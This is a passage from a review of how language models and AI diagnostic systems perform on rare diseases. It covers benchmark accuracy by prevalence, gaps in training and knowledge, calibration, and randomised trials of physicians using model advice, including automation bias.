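
The model alone scored about 10 points lower on the real patients, while the full system scored 39 points lower. The researchers used GPT-5.4 for the published cases and GPT-5.3 for the network's patients, but that can hardly explain such a difference. They attribute it to the greater complexity of the network's patients. Another possibility is that the databases were especially helpful on published cases because curators had used some of the same publications to fill them. Whatever the reason, the result makes it doubtful that the 17-point advantage that systems with additions had in the pooled results would carry over to patients like these.

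Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-RD*, studied hospital patients instead of referrals to a specialist network. They sampled 1,000 people from a US hospital database, and a program found possible mentions of rare diseases in the notes of 223. Four medical students checked these mentions, and the final test included the 145 patients for whom at least three agreed. The program then extracted HPO terms from their discharge summaries.

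It found an average of 128 terms per patient, compared with 14 in the ten-language test. Unlike a typical case report, a discharge summary also includes problems unrelated to the rare disease. The best of the five models, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked 20.3% of the rare diseases first and 40.1% in its top ten. All the models did better on patients who had more of the typical features of their disease.

This test could overstate or understate the accuracy of language models on real patients. The discharge summaries described the whole hospital stay, including any tests and treatment that followed the diagnosis, so the models may have had more information than they would at admission. But Eiz AlDin and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and gave them lists of terms rather than the notes. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the leading commercial models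 of 2026, or about models such as RaDaR that read whole records.

RaDaR's top-5 accuracy on admission records was between 48% and 84%, depending on the hospital. Patients at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network are among the hardest to diagnose, so a hospital whose patients have better-known diseases may see higher accuracy than the network's results suggest. But all of these tests used only patients with a known diagnosis, so they can't show how well a model would perform for the many people who never receive one.

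The evidence lacks a prospective test, in which researchers choose a model, give it each new patient's record as it stands that day, and wait to learn the actual diagnosis. The model could not have seen the answer in training, because nobody would know it yet. Researchers could also count the tests and referrals that each wrong suggestion led to. Nguyen and colleagues found no such study among the 15 they pooled. Chen and colleagues note that a trial in routine care could take years. By then, hospitals would probably be using newer models.

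### Patients without a rare disease

Most of these tests also give the model information that a physician doesn't have at a first visit. Shyr and colleagues told their models that the patient had an undiagnosed rare disease, Chimirri and colleagues stated that the case was genetic, and Eiz AlDin and colleagues asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. These instructions remove the need to consider whether the patient has a common disease.

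Top-k accuracy gives a model no credit for saying that the evidence is too weak for a diagnosis, and it would count a refusal as a miss. In the ten-language test, GPT-4o returned a list of diagnoses for all but one of the 4,917 English cases, and 3,384 of those lists contained no answer that the scoring software recognised as correct.

In *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (2026), Liu, Zheng and colleagues argue that even advanced models can't reliably tell common diseases from rare ones. Their system, Hygieia, first estimates which kind of disease the patient has and then uses a different diagnostic procedure for each. If the estimate is wrong, a patient with a common illness may get a list of rare diseases.

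Even a fairly accurate first step can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 of 1,000 patients at a general clinic have a rare disease that nobody has recognised. A model flags 80% of these patients and 5% of everyone else:

| Illustrative numbers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 patients with an unrecognised rare disease | 4 | 1 |
| 995 other patients | about 50 | about 945 |

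Only about 1 in 13 of the flagged patients has a rare disease. If the same model were used at a genetics clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients have one, it would flag 400 of them and 25 of the other 500, so about 94% of its alerts would be right. The model is equally good at telling the two groups apart in both clinics. Its alerts are right more often at the genetics clinic only because more of the patients there have a rare disease, and a test made up only of rare disease patients can't show this effect.

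RareLens is one of the few systems with a published test on both kinds of patient. In the main test of its screening step, it wrongly flagged 6.5% of patients without a rare disease. It seems to have wrongly flagged a considerably larger share in the comparison with 23 physicians. There, it correctly flagged 78.4% of the patients with a rare disease, and Chen and colleagues report that overall accuracy for RareLens and the physicians ranged from 76.4% to 82.9%. If both figures are right, RareLens must have wrongly flagged between 15% and 24% of the patients without a rare disease. In the illustrative general clinic, that would mean roughly 150 to 240 false alerts for about 4 true ones.

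The way the developers collected their cases may explain part of this difference. They found case reports by searching for the names of rare diseases, and took other cases from hospital records. If most patients with rare diseases came from the case reports and most of the others from the hospital, a model could tell the two groups apart partly by how the cases were written. The developers converted all the cases to a standard format, which would have removed some of these clues but perhaps not all.

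Chen and colleagues suggest that each clinic could set its own alert threshold, depending on how many unnecessary referrals it can accept. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but would also miss more patients. If the illustrative clinic cut its false-alert rate from 5% to 1%, it would still have about 10 false alerts for every 1,000 patients, and at most 4 true ones.

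## Why errors stay frequent on the rarest diseases

Even among patients who have a rare disease, language models make far more mistakes on the rarest ones. Jiang, Fu and colleagues measured the difference on a sample of 2,000 published cases in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026). They gave every system the same HPO terms and grouped the results by each disease's prevalence in Orphanet. The table shows top-1 accuracy for some of the systems.

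| System | Diseases affecting at least 1 in 100,000 | Diseases affecting fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general model | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning turned on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Profile-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The last row shows a simple curated tool that the researchers wrote, with profiles of 8,553 diseases. Its accuracy was only six points lower on the rarer diseases, which suggests that the recorded features often point to the right disease and that the language models miss it. But the tool's score is uncertain because its profiles and the test cases share some sources. Under the researchers' strictest control for this, its accuracy on the rarer diseases was only 5.2%.

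The size of the accuracy gap between more common and rarer diseases also depends on whether patients or diseases are weighted equally. Eight small models were roughly 9 to 25 times as accurate on the more common diseases when every patient counted equally, but only about 2 to 6 times as accurate when every disease counted equally.

Larger models narrow the gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was four times as accurate as the small Llama model on the rarer diseases, but about a quarter more accurate on the others. Turning on reasoning seems to add almost four points, but the model then returned no usable answer for 90 patients. Among patients with an answer in both settings, the gain was 1.9 points. All the language models in this test had open weights, so the leading closed models of late 2026 may do better.

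### Thin knowledge that models use badly

One possible cause is that the models have learned too little about rare diseases. In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) tested this without using patients. They gave six models the names of 10,892 Orphanet entries and asked for each disease's main features and the genes that cause it. (Orphanet counts fewer rare diseases than this, probably because its count leaves out groups and subtypes.) Two models were commercial, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and four were open, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

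The researchers converted the answers into HPO terms and compared them with curated profiles using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

If a model and a database each list 15 features and three match, the index is 3 ÷ 27, or 0.11. The median was below 0.10 for all six models. With lists of that length, a typical answer would share at most two features with the curated profile. The results changed little when the count included only features that patients often have.

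The index understates the models' accuracy because it gives no credit for near matches, such as "seizure" in place of "absence seizure". On a measure that gives partial credit, the commercial models had a median of about 0.55 and the open models about 0.40. But the smaller models' near matches were often very general terms, such as "intellectual disability", which fit hundreds of diseases and do little to distinguish them.

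The curated profiles are also incomplete. Groza and colleagues checked 130 features that the commercial models had proposed in parts of the body that Orphanet's profile of the disease did not cover. About 42% had support in published case reports, 27% were already in OMIM, and 31% were wrong.

The models did better on genes. For the median disease, Claude named 64% of the known genes and GPT-4o 61%, though both also added genes that the databases don't link to the disease. Genes are probably easier to learn because a gene usually appears in print under one standard symbol, while authors describe the same clinical feature in many ways.

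Groza and colleagues found no meaningful link between how common a disease is and how well the models' profiles matched the curated ones. If that is right, limited knowledge helps explain why models do badly on rare diseases in general, but not why they do worst on the rarest. However, the comparison could include only diseases with a curated profile, and about 60% of the Orphanet entries have none. Many of the excluded diseases are probably among the least studied, where a model's knowledge is likely to be most limited.

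The researchers then tested whether the models' profiles were good enough to diagnose patients. They substituted them for the curated profiles in LIRICAL, the tool that weighs each feature by how strongly it favours a disease, and ran it on about 8,000 published cases. LIRICAL found the right disease about as often with Claude's profiles as with Orphanet's, and GPT-4o's came close. All three did worse than the HPO profiles LIRICAL normally uses. But when the researchers gave the models the patients' features and asked for a diagnosis directly, the models rarely ranked the correct disease in their top ten for more than 10% of cases.

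A poor profile can still work in LIRICAL because it only has to fit the patient better than the profiles of other diseases. Suppose a patient has ten recorded features, and the model's profile of the true disease includes only three, two of them unusual. If most other profiles include none of the ten or only a common one, the true disease will still rank near the top.

A model writing a profile is also given the disease's name and supplies the features, whereas a model diagnosing a patient has to come up with the name, and nothing prompts it to consider that particular disease. LIRICAL avoids this problem by scoring every disease in its database, but some of a language model's errors on rare diseases happen even though it has useful information about the right one. Eiz AlDin and colleagues similarly attributed most misses among their hospital patients to poor ranking rather than missing features.

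The difference between knowledge and ranking may be smaller than it appears from these results. When Chimirri and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same public collection, with more lenient rules for subtypes, its lists included the correct disease in 31.2% of cases. Groza and colleagues also ran LIRICAL only on patients whose disease had a profile, which made its task easier.

Still, the finding suggests a practical remedy. Software could ask the model about each candidate disease in turn, rather than rely on a single open question. Using models to improve the curated profiles seems to help less. When the researchers supplemented LIRICAL's usual profiles with features that both commercial models had proposed, its results improved by only about 0.5%.

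### Diseases missing from training

Further training on solved cases can make a model much better at the diseases in those cases and worse at all the others. The clearest example is MINT, a small model that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization*. It scored much higher on diseases in its training than on other diseases.

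The researchers used a second program, trained on facial photographs and clinical text, to rank about 528 diseases for each of 6,522 training examples. They treated the ten highest-ranked diseases as good answers and the ten lowest as bad ones, always placing the true diagnosis first among the good answers. They then trained the Llama model to prefer the good answers and tested it on 5,980 clinical notes that software had generated from published cases.

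| Top-1 accuracy | 72 diseases in training | 396 other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| MINT | 47.6% | 7.0% |
| Original model with reference text | 26.5% | 13.8% |

Training made the model worse at the 396 other diseases. MINT's low score on them can't simply mean that they were harder, because the original model had done better on them than on the 72. Top-10 accuracy on them also fell by about half, from 20.0% to 10.5%. Of the 396, 377 had never appeared among either the good or the bad answers, so the training had pushed the model towards a different set of diseases. More than 99% of MINT's answers still contained real disease names, and a physician reading one would have had no sign that the patient's disease was outside its training.

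Nguyen and colleagues' second example is RareSeek-R1, which did much better at the hospitals that supplied its training data than on RareBench. This comparison is weaker evidence because the model received full records at the hospitals but only HPO terms on RareBench.

The rarest diseases have few or no published cases to train on, so Chen and colleagues added synthetic cases to RaDaR's training data. Their program starts with up to three frequent features from a disease's Orphanet profile and adds others according to how often patients have them. To imitate real records, which are imprecise and incomplete, it then makes some features vaguer, mixes in a few from similar diseases and may drop others. GPT-4o writes a case from the resulting features without being given the diagnosis, which makes a textbook description less likely. It then receives the diagnosis and corrects anything implausible.

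Real case reports covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than 1 in a million people. Adding synthetic cases raised coverage to 32.8%. The researchers then trained a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model with and without the synthetic cases. Including them raised the model's accuracy on these diseases by 7.3 points, the largest gain for any prevalence group.

That is a real improvement, but two thirds of these diseases still have no training cases. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases are missing from RaDaR's training, mostly because nobody has recorded their features in a form the program could use. Adding synthetic cases for the same diseases raises accuracy slowly. Over the range Chen and colleagues tested, from 1 to 30 synthetic cases per disease, each doubling raised accuracy by about 6% of its previous value, or roughly two percentage points for a model at 39%. A model can also learn from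 synthetic cases only what is already in the profiles or in GPT-4o.

Another remedy is to let the model look up diseases it has not learned. In the MINT experiment, reference text raised the original model's accuracy on the 396 diseases by only 2.5 points. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain for a small Qwen model, whose accuracy on descriptions of 121 diseases from China's official catalogue rose from 47.9% to 79.3% when it could look up text. However, the text consisted of GPT-4o's answers to the same descriptions, and 90.1% of those answers were right. The result shows that a small model can copy a better model's answers, but it doesn't show that looking things up would help with a new patient.

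The liteOdyssey results are a better guide, because databases raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by about eight points there even without the written procedure. But a database can't help if it has no entry for the disease or if the model searches for the wrong disease.

### Information that never reaches the model

A model can also fail because its input lacks the decisive clue. When RaDaR received only HPO terms, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 35.1% at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Chen and colleagues found that its top-5 accuracy also fell from 72.6% to 28.6% at Xuanwu Hospital and from 84.1% to 55.6% at Xijing Hospital. The model and the patients were the same with both kinds of input, so the drop must come from the missing information and RaDaR's lack of training on lists of terms.

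Lost detail is one of the easier causes of error to fix, since the hospital already has the full record. But it doesn't explain why accuracy is lowest on the rarest diseases. Jiang and colleagues gave every model the same kind of terms for all patients and still found a large gap in accuracy. Losing details might do more harm when a very rare disease differs from a better-known one in only one way, such as the order in which symptoms appeared. Chen and colleagues did not report the drop in accuracy separately for the rarest diseases, so their results can't confirm this.

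Information may also be missing because nobody has collected it yet. This probably explains much of why RaDaR scored 42.5% on early case reports and 70.3% on complete ones, although the two sets did not contain exactly the same cases. Using a better model made less difference, as RaDaR scored seven points higher than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on the early reports.

Some of these early misses aren't really mistakes, because no model can reliably put the right disease first when a patient's first symptoms fit thirty diseases equally well. The best answer in that case is a test that would narrow the list. In RaDaR's visit-by-visit study, each new imaging or procedure result raised the odds that a wrong list would become a right one by about 15%. New symptoms, laboratory results and treatments had no clear effect.

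Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, found a similar pattern in 21 general models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They tested the models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and had to list possible diagnoses, then give tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment plan. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the research, reports that all 21 models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. The models often failed more than 80% of the time on the early list of possible diagnoses.

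The 80% figure makes the models look worse than they were. To pass a question, a model had to choose every correct option and no incorrect one, so a list with four of five plausible diseases counted as a failure. In a statistical analysis of accuracy on individual questions, Rao and colleagues found a gap of about 21 percentage points between early lists and final diagnoses, which is large but much smaller than the failure rates imply.

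Rao and colleagues think the models settle on a single answer too soon, whereas physicians keep several possibilities open. The scores fit that explanation but don't prove it, because an early list of possible diagnoses is harder to get completely right than a final answer. The researchers also turned off web search and optional reasoning settings, and they didn't choose the cases to test rare diseases. Models designed for reasoning did better overall but were still weakest on the early lists.

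For a patient with a rare disease, drawing up the early list of possible diagnoses is probably the most important step. If the disease isn't on the list, the physician may never order the test that would have made the final diagnosis easy.

### The pull towards common diseases

When a patient's symptoms fit both a common disease and a rare one, a good diagnostician usually favours the common one. Bayes' rule gives the right amount of preference. For two diseases, A and B:

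P(A | findings) ÷ P(B | findings) = (prevalence of A ÷ prevalence of B) × (P(findings | A) ÷ P(findings | B))

Suppose disease A affects 1 in 10,000 people and disease B affects 1 in 10 million, so A is 1,000 times as likely before any findings are considered. If the patient's findings are 50 times as likely in B as in A, A is still 20 times as likely to be the diagnosis, and a model should rank it first. About 1 patient in 21 with these findings will have B, and the model will be wrong about that patient even though its ranking was correct given the findings. But if the findings are 5,000 times as likely in B, then B is five times as likely as A, and a model that still ranks A first has made an error.

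A test that counts only correct first answers can't distinguish these two situations. Test collections also contain far more patients with very rare diseases than an ordinary clinic, so a model that correctly allows for prevalence will lose points. A tool that starts by treating all diseases as equally likely, as LIRICAL did when Jiang and colleagues ran it, has an advantage in such a test that it might not have in a general clinic.

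*MoBayes* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of a pull toward common diagnoses. It describes a system that uses a language model for the conversation and a probability calculation for the diagnosis. Its developers tested it on 49 diseases from DDXPlus, a public set of simulated patients, and divided the diseases into three groups by prevalence. GPT-5.4 on its own did much worse on the least common group, while the combined system did about equally well on all three. GPT-5.4 also declined to answer more often for the least common group, but was still less accurate when it did answer.

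The developers attribute the decline to the training text, in which common diseases appear more often. That is plausible, but part of the decline could reflect a reasonable preference for likelier diseases. The least common third of a list of 49 diseases is also very different from the thousands of diseases in Orphanet, so the result is little help in estimating how strong the preference for common diseases is when the patient has an ultra-rare one.

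Other examples are harder to defend. Prevalence can't justify GPT-4's habit of suggesting the gene FOXG1, because the diseases it causes are rare too.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar error in patients with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, whose features included intellectual disability, excessive hair and eyebrows that meet in the middle. A version of their model trained only on correct answers ranked hypertrichosis, or excessive hair growth, first. The researchers suspect that the word "hirsutism" in the description was so closely tied to "hypertrichosis" in medical text that it outweighed the more specific facial feature. MINT, which was also trained on rejected answers, ranked Cornelia de Lange syndrome first. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the point, so the cases don't show how common the error is.

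Rarer diseases are usually written about less, so the effects of prevalence and exposure in training are hard to separate. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate them by comparing diseases that appear about equally often in text. The accuracy gap between more common and rarer diseases hardly changed, but they had too few matched pairs to rule out exposure in training as the cause.

Better models may reduce the unjustified part of the preference for common diseases, but the rest should remain. How strongly a model should favour common diseases depends on the patient. At a first visit, common explanations deserve most of the weight. At a genetics clinic, other doctors have often ruled them out already, and the model needs that information. It would also help to list the most likely explanations separately from rare diseases worth testing for, since a rare disease could then get the physician's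 attention even when a common one is more likely.

### Diseases newer than the model

A model can't have learned about a disease first described after its training data ended. Groza and colleagues therefore expect models to do worse on newly defined diseases, but they did not test this. The closest measurement comes from *LiveClin*, where GPT-5 scored lower on newer cases, though the lower score could also have other causes.

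Diseases added after a model's training data ends probably have little effect on its average accuracy. Orphanet adds about 123 diseases a year to a list of more than 6,500, so a model with year-old training data would miss at most about 2% of the list for this reason, and less if some were already in the literature. But if a patient has one of the missed diseases, a model without search has almost no chance of naming it. New links between genes and known diseases cause the same problem, and they matter most when a hospital reanalyses an old genome.

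Search is a better remedy than a larger model because it can find a paper published last month. But it may not help if the model never searches for the new disease, and curated databases take time to add new diseases. Hospitals could test for this weakness by comparing a model's accuracy on diseases first described before and after its training ended, with search on and off. Several hospitals would have to pool their cases, because each would have only a few qualifying patients.

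### Why confidence scores can't make up for low accuracy

Errors on the rarest diseases may be hard to prevent, but reliable confidence scores would help identify which of a model's answers to trust. The small models that Jiang and colleagues tested were far too confident about the rarer diseases, although some were still good at giving their correct answers higher scores than their wrong ones.

Even perfect confidence scores would not have made the small Llama model reliable on rarer diseases, because too few of its answers were correct. If a model is right for a share p of patients and a hospital uses only its most confident answers, for a share c of patients, the accuracy of those answers can't exceed p ÷ c. The Llama model was right for 4.6% of the 939 patients with rarer diseases, or about 43 people. If a hospital used only the most confident 10% of its answers, at most 43 of those 94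 answers, or 46%, would be right.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave enough correct answers to fill that 10%, so the limit for larger models depends on how well their confidence scores identify the correct answers. Accuracy has to improve before better confidence scores can help much.

Jiang and colleagues had more success with their profile-matching program. They used its first choice only when it scored well ahead of the second. For the tenth of patients with the widest gaps between the two scores, the first choice was right 71% of the time. But the gap tends to grow with the number of recorded features, so none of the 217 patients with only one or two was in that group. Patients at a first visit often have few recorded features, so this method would rarely help them.

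## Whether physicians catch the model's errors

A model's confidence scores poorly predict its errors on the rarest diseases, so physicians have to find most of those errors themselves. Researchers have tested physicians working with models in several trials, mostly on written cases of common diseases. Physicians usually did better with a model than without one, but worse than the model did alone.

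### Physicians with and without a model

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

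That last score makes GPT-4 look somewhat better than it is. The researchers had refined their own prompt for it, while the physicians got no training in using it. The score also comes from only three runs through six cases. The researchers left out "exceedingly rare" cases, so the trial can't show how physicians would use a model on rare diseases. But it did show that physicians can gain little from access to a very good source of answers.

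Later trials found larger gains. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on language models. Those who could use a model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The course may explain why they gained so much more than the Americans, but they also started from a much lower score, and the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

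In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the six American cases with a customised GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with the physician's and criticised both. Physicians' scores rose from 75% to between 82% and 85%, depending on whether the physician or the model assessed the case first.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 as an aid in diagnosing complex kidney cases. Three quarters of the 97 participants were nephrologists, and each participant could list up to three diagnoses per case. The list included the correct diagnosis in 37.2% of answers without GPT-5 and 57.5% with it. Physicians without GPT-5 had no other reference to consult, which probably made the gap wider than it would be in a hospital.

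In a dermatology study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from CORA. CORA is built on the open model Llama 4 and cites sources for its answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice.

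| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, US, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| General medicine, Pakistan, after training | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| General medicine, US, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Skin disease, CORA | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The trials scored answers in different ways, so comparisons between rows mean little. The model alone scored highest in every row, although its lead over assisted physicians in the third row could be due to chance. Written cases favour the models because someone has already gathered the relevant facts and there is a single right answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that, across the wider literature, clinicians with a model do better on average than those without one, but that the effects vary and the risk of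 bias is substantial.

In the kidney trial, accuracy was lost when physicians passed over correct suggestions from GPT-5. In 178 cases, the physician's first list of diagnoses was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Physicians adopted the right diagnosis in 85 of these cases but not in the other 93.

People who know less may be more likely to accept a suggestion. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* included a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Of the students who could use a language model, 85.3% ranked this diagnosis first, while none of the other students did. That is a large benefit, but the models must usually have given the right answer, so the case can't show what the students would have done with a wrong one.

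### Errors planted in the advice

Researchers can test how physicians respond to wrong advice by deliberately giving them some. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial, later published in *NEJM AI*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them.

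The researchers gave one group the recommendations unaltered and inserted errors into three of the six for the other group. The trial's registration, listed on Veeva as *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, calls for subtle, clinically significant errors that trained doctors should still be able to identify. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

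Physicians scored 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the altered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was altered in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, scores on the altered cases must have been about 28 points lower.

All physicians in the trial received a model's advice, either flawed or error-free, so the trial doesn't show that they would do better without it. In the earlier Pakistani trial, physicians with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Different physicians took part, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that flawed advice was worse than no advice.

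An error in every second case is realistic for rare diseases, since 57% of first suggestions were wrong in the pooled tests. The planted errors themselves may be less realistic. Models often mistake a rare disease for a similar, better-known one, and that could be harder to spot than an error that researchers designed to be identifiable.

Physicians make some of the same mistakes as the model even when they can't see its suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8%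 if it was hidden.

The 17-point difference could be chance, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The 38.8% still means that much of the agreement with wrong suggestions isn't automation bias, since a physician who would have made the same mistake alone has no reason to object to it. This may happen often with rare diseases, because physicians and models both tend to choose the better-known condition.

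Experience gives physicians some protection against a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Hardly any physician has as much experience with an ultra-rare disease as those very experienced radiologists had with mammograms.

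Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

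The warnings might work less well on rare diseases. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three rating models had a good chance of noticing them. If all the models have learned too little about an ultra-rare disease, they may make the same mistake. The physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

### RaDaR's trial on rare diseases

Chen and colleagues ran the trial most relevant to rare diseases. They recruited 84 Chinese physicians in paediatrics, internal medicine and neurology to test RaDaR, their open rare disease model, and 76 finished. Each physician worked on five real cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, with records that ended before the diagnosis or any definitive test.

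The physicians first answered from their own knowledge, then tried the same cases again with help. Forty could search the internet but not use a language model, while the other 36 had both the internet and RaDaR. After each case they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The table counts a rating of 4 or 5 as high. Its last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| Share of cases | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
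|---|---|---|
| Right from own knowledge | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Right with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong with help, high confidence | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Wrong with help, lower confidence | 52.5% | 17.2% |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21 percentage points over internet search (95% confidence interval 11 to 32), and physicians in both groups spent just under four minutes on a case. This is good evidence that a model can help ordinary physicians with rare diseases. The size of the gain is less certain, because reviewers also accepted "closely related" diagnoses as correct. Uneven dropout could also have affected the result a little. Assuming the researchers split the 84 physicians evenly, six dropped out of the RaDaR group and two out of the other.

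Physicians using RaDaR had high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for physicians using the internet alone. RaDaR reduced wrong diagnoses by almost a third, but increased high-confidence wrong diagnoses from about 20 to 33 per 100 cases.

A model can raise both accuracy and overconfidence because it affects the cases it gets wrong as well as those it gets right. A physician who has searched the internet for four minutes and found nothing that fits knows that the final answer is a guess. With RaDaR, the same physician has a list of named diseases and an argument for them, whether or not the list includes the right one. The list helps physicians correct many wrong diagnoses, but it makes other wrong diagnoses look better supported than they are. The trial didn't test this explanation, though it fits the results.

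Confident diagnoses may have been as reliable with RaDaR as without it. If, for illustration, physicians were highly confident in 80% of their right diagnoses in both groups, about 54% of the confident diagnoses in each group would have been right. But physicians made many more confident diagnoses with RaDaR, so more patients had a wrong diagnosis that their physician saw little reason to question. This is dangerous because doubt often leads a physician to order another test or refer the patient to a specialist.

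All 50 cases in the trial were rare diseases, so it couldn't show how often RaDaR would lead physicians to suspect a rare disease in someone with a common one. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare each physician's answer with RaDaR's answer to the same case. Physicians did better overall, but the results don't show how many of RaDaR's errors they caught or how many of its correct answers they rejected.

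### When review raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Those two missing numbers determine whether review improves on the model. Let p be the probability that the model is right and o the fraction of its right answers that physicians wrongly reject. Let c be the fraction of its errors from which physicians recover, meaning that they reach the right diagnosis anyway. Then:

joint accuracy = p(1 − o) + (1 − p)c

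The first term covers right answers that survive review, and the second covers errors that physicians turn into right diagnoses. Suppose that c is 0.2 and o is 0.1. These values are illustrative, as are the other values in this table:

| | Model right 45% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians recover from 20% of errors | 51.5% | 83.0% |
| Physicians recover from 5% of errors | 43.3% | 81.5% |

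In the first row, review raises the weaker model's accuracy from 45% to 51.5% but lowers the stronger model's from 90% to 83%. The physicians are equally skilled in both cases, but the stronger model gives them fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject by mistake. In the second row, where physicians correct only one error in twenty, review lowers the accuracy of both models.

Review raises accuracy only if p, the model's accuracy, is below c ÷ (c + o), where c is the share of the model's errors that physicians correct and o is the share of its correct diagnoses that they wrongly override. This threshold is 67% in the first row and 33% in the second. A model that is often wrong on rare diseases is more likely to fall below a given threshold, but physicians are also least able to correct its errors on these diseases, so c may be low, which would lower the threshold.

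The formula gives no credit to a physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one, although rejecting it may spare the patient a harmful treatment. How much this omission matters depends on the consequences of each error.

Chanda and colleagues published enough detail to estimate both rates. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, and physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 of those, so o was about 10%. CORA was wrong in the other 92, and physicians ended with the right answer in 31, so c was about 34%. At those rates, review helps only if the model is right less than 76% of the time. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, and physicians using it were right 82.6% of the time.

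In all 31 cases where the physician ended with the right answer despite CORA's error, the physician had chosen that answer before seeing CORA's. In the 44 cases where both were wrong at first, no physician ended with the right answer.

That is a bad sign for rare diseases. Physicians in RaDaR's trial diagnosed only about 12% of cases correctly on their own and 28% with internet search, and the cases that a model gets wrong are probably harder than average. So c is likely to be well below the 34% from dermatology, where the right answer was always among a few printed options.

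In the kidney trial, physicians rejected right answers much more often. They passed over GPT-5's right suggestion in 93 cases, and the published counts imply that GPT-5 was right in at most 247, so they rejected at least 38% of its right suggestions. But only one of the 69 lists that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. These physicians seem to have kept to their own opinions, right or wrong, which protected them from GPT-5's errors but led them to miss many of its right answers.

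The trial with planted errors gives a rough estimate of c. If both groups again did equally well on the unaltered cases, physicians still put the right diagnosis first in between 54% and 62% of the altered ones. This range is probably too high for rare diseases, because it includes physicians who never consulted the model and the errors were meant to be identifiable.

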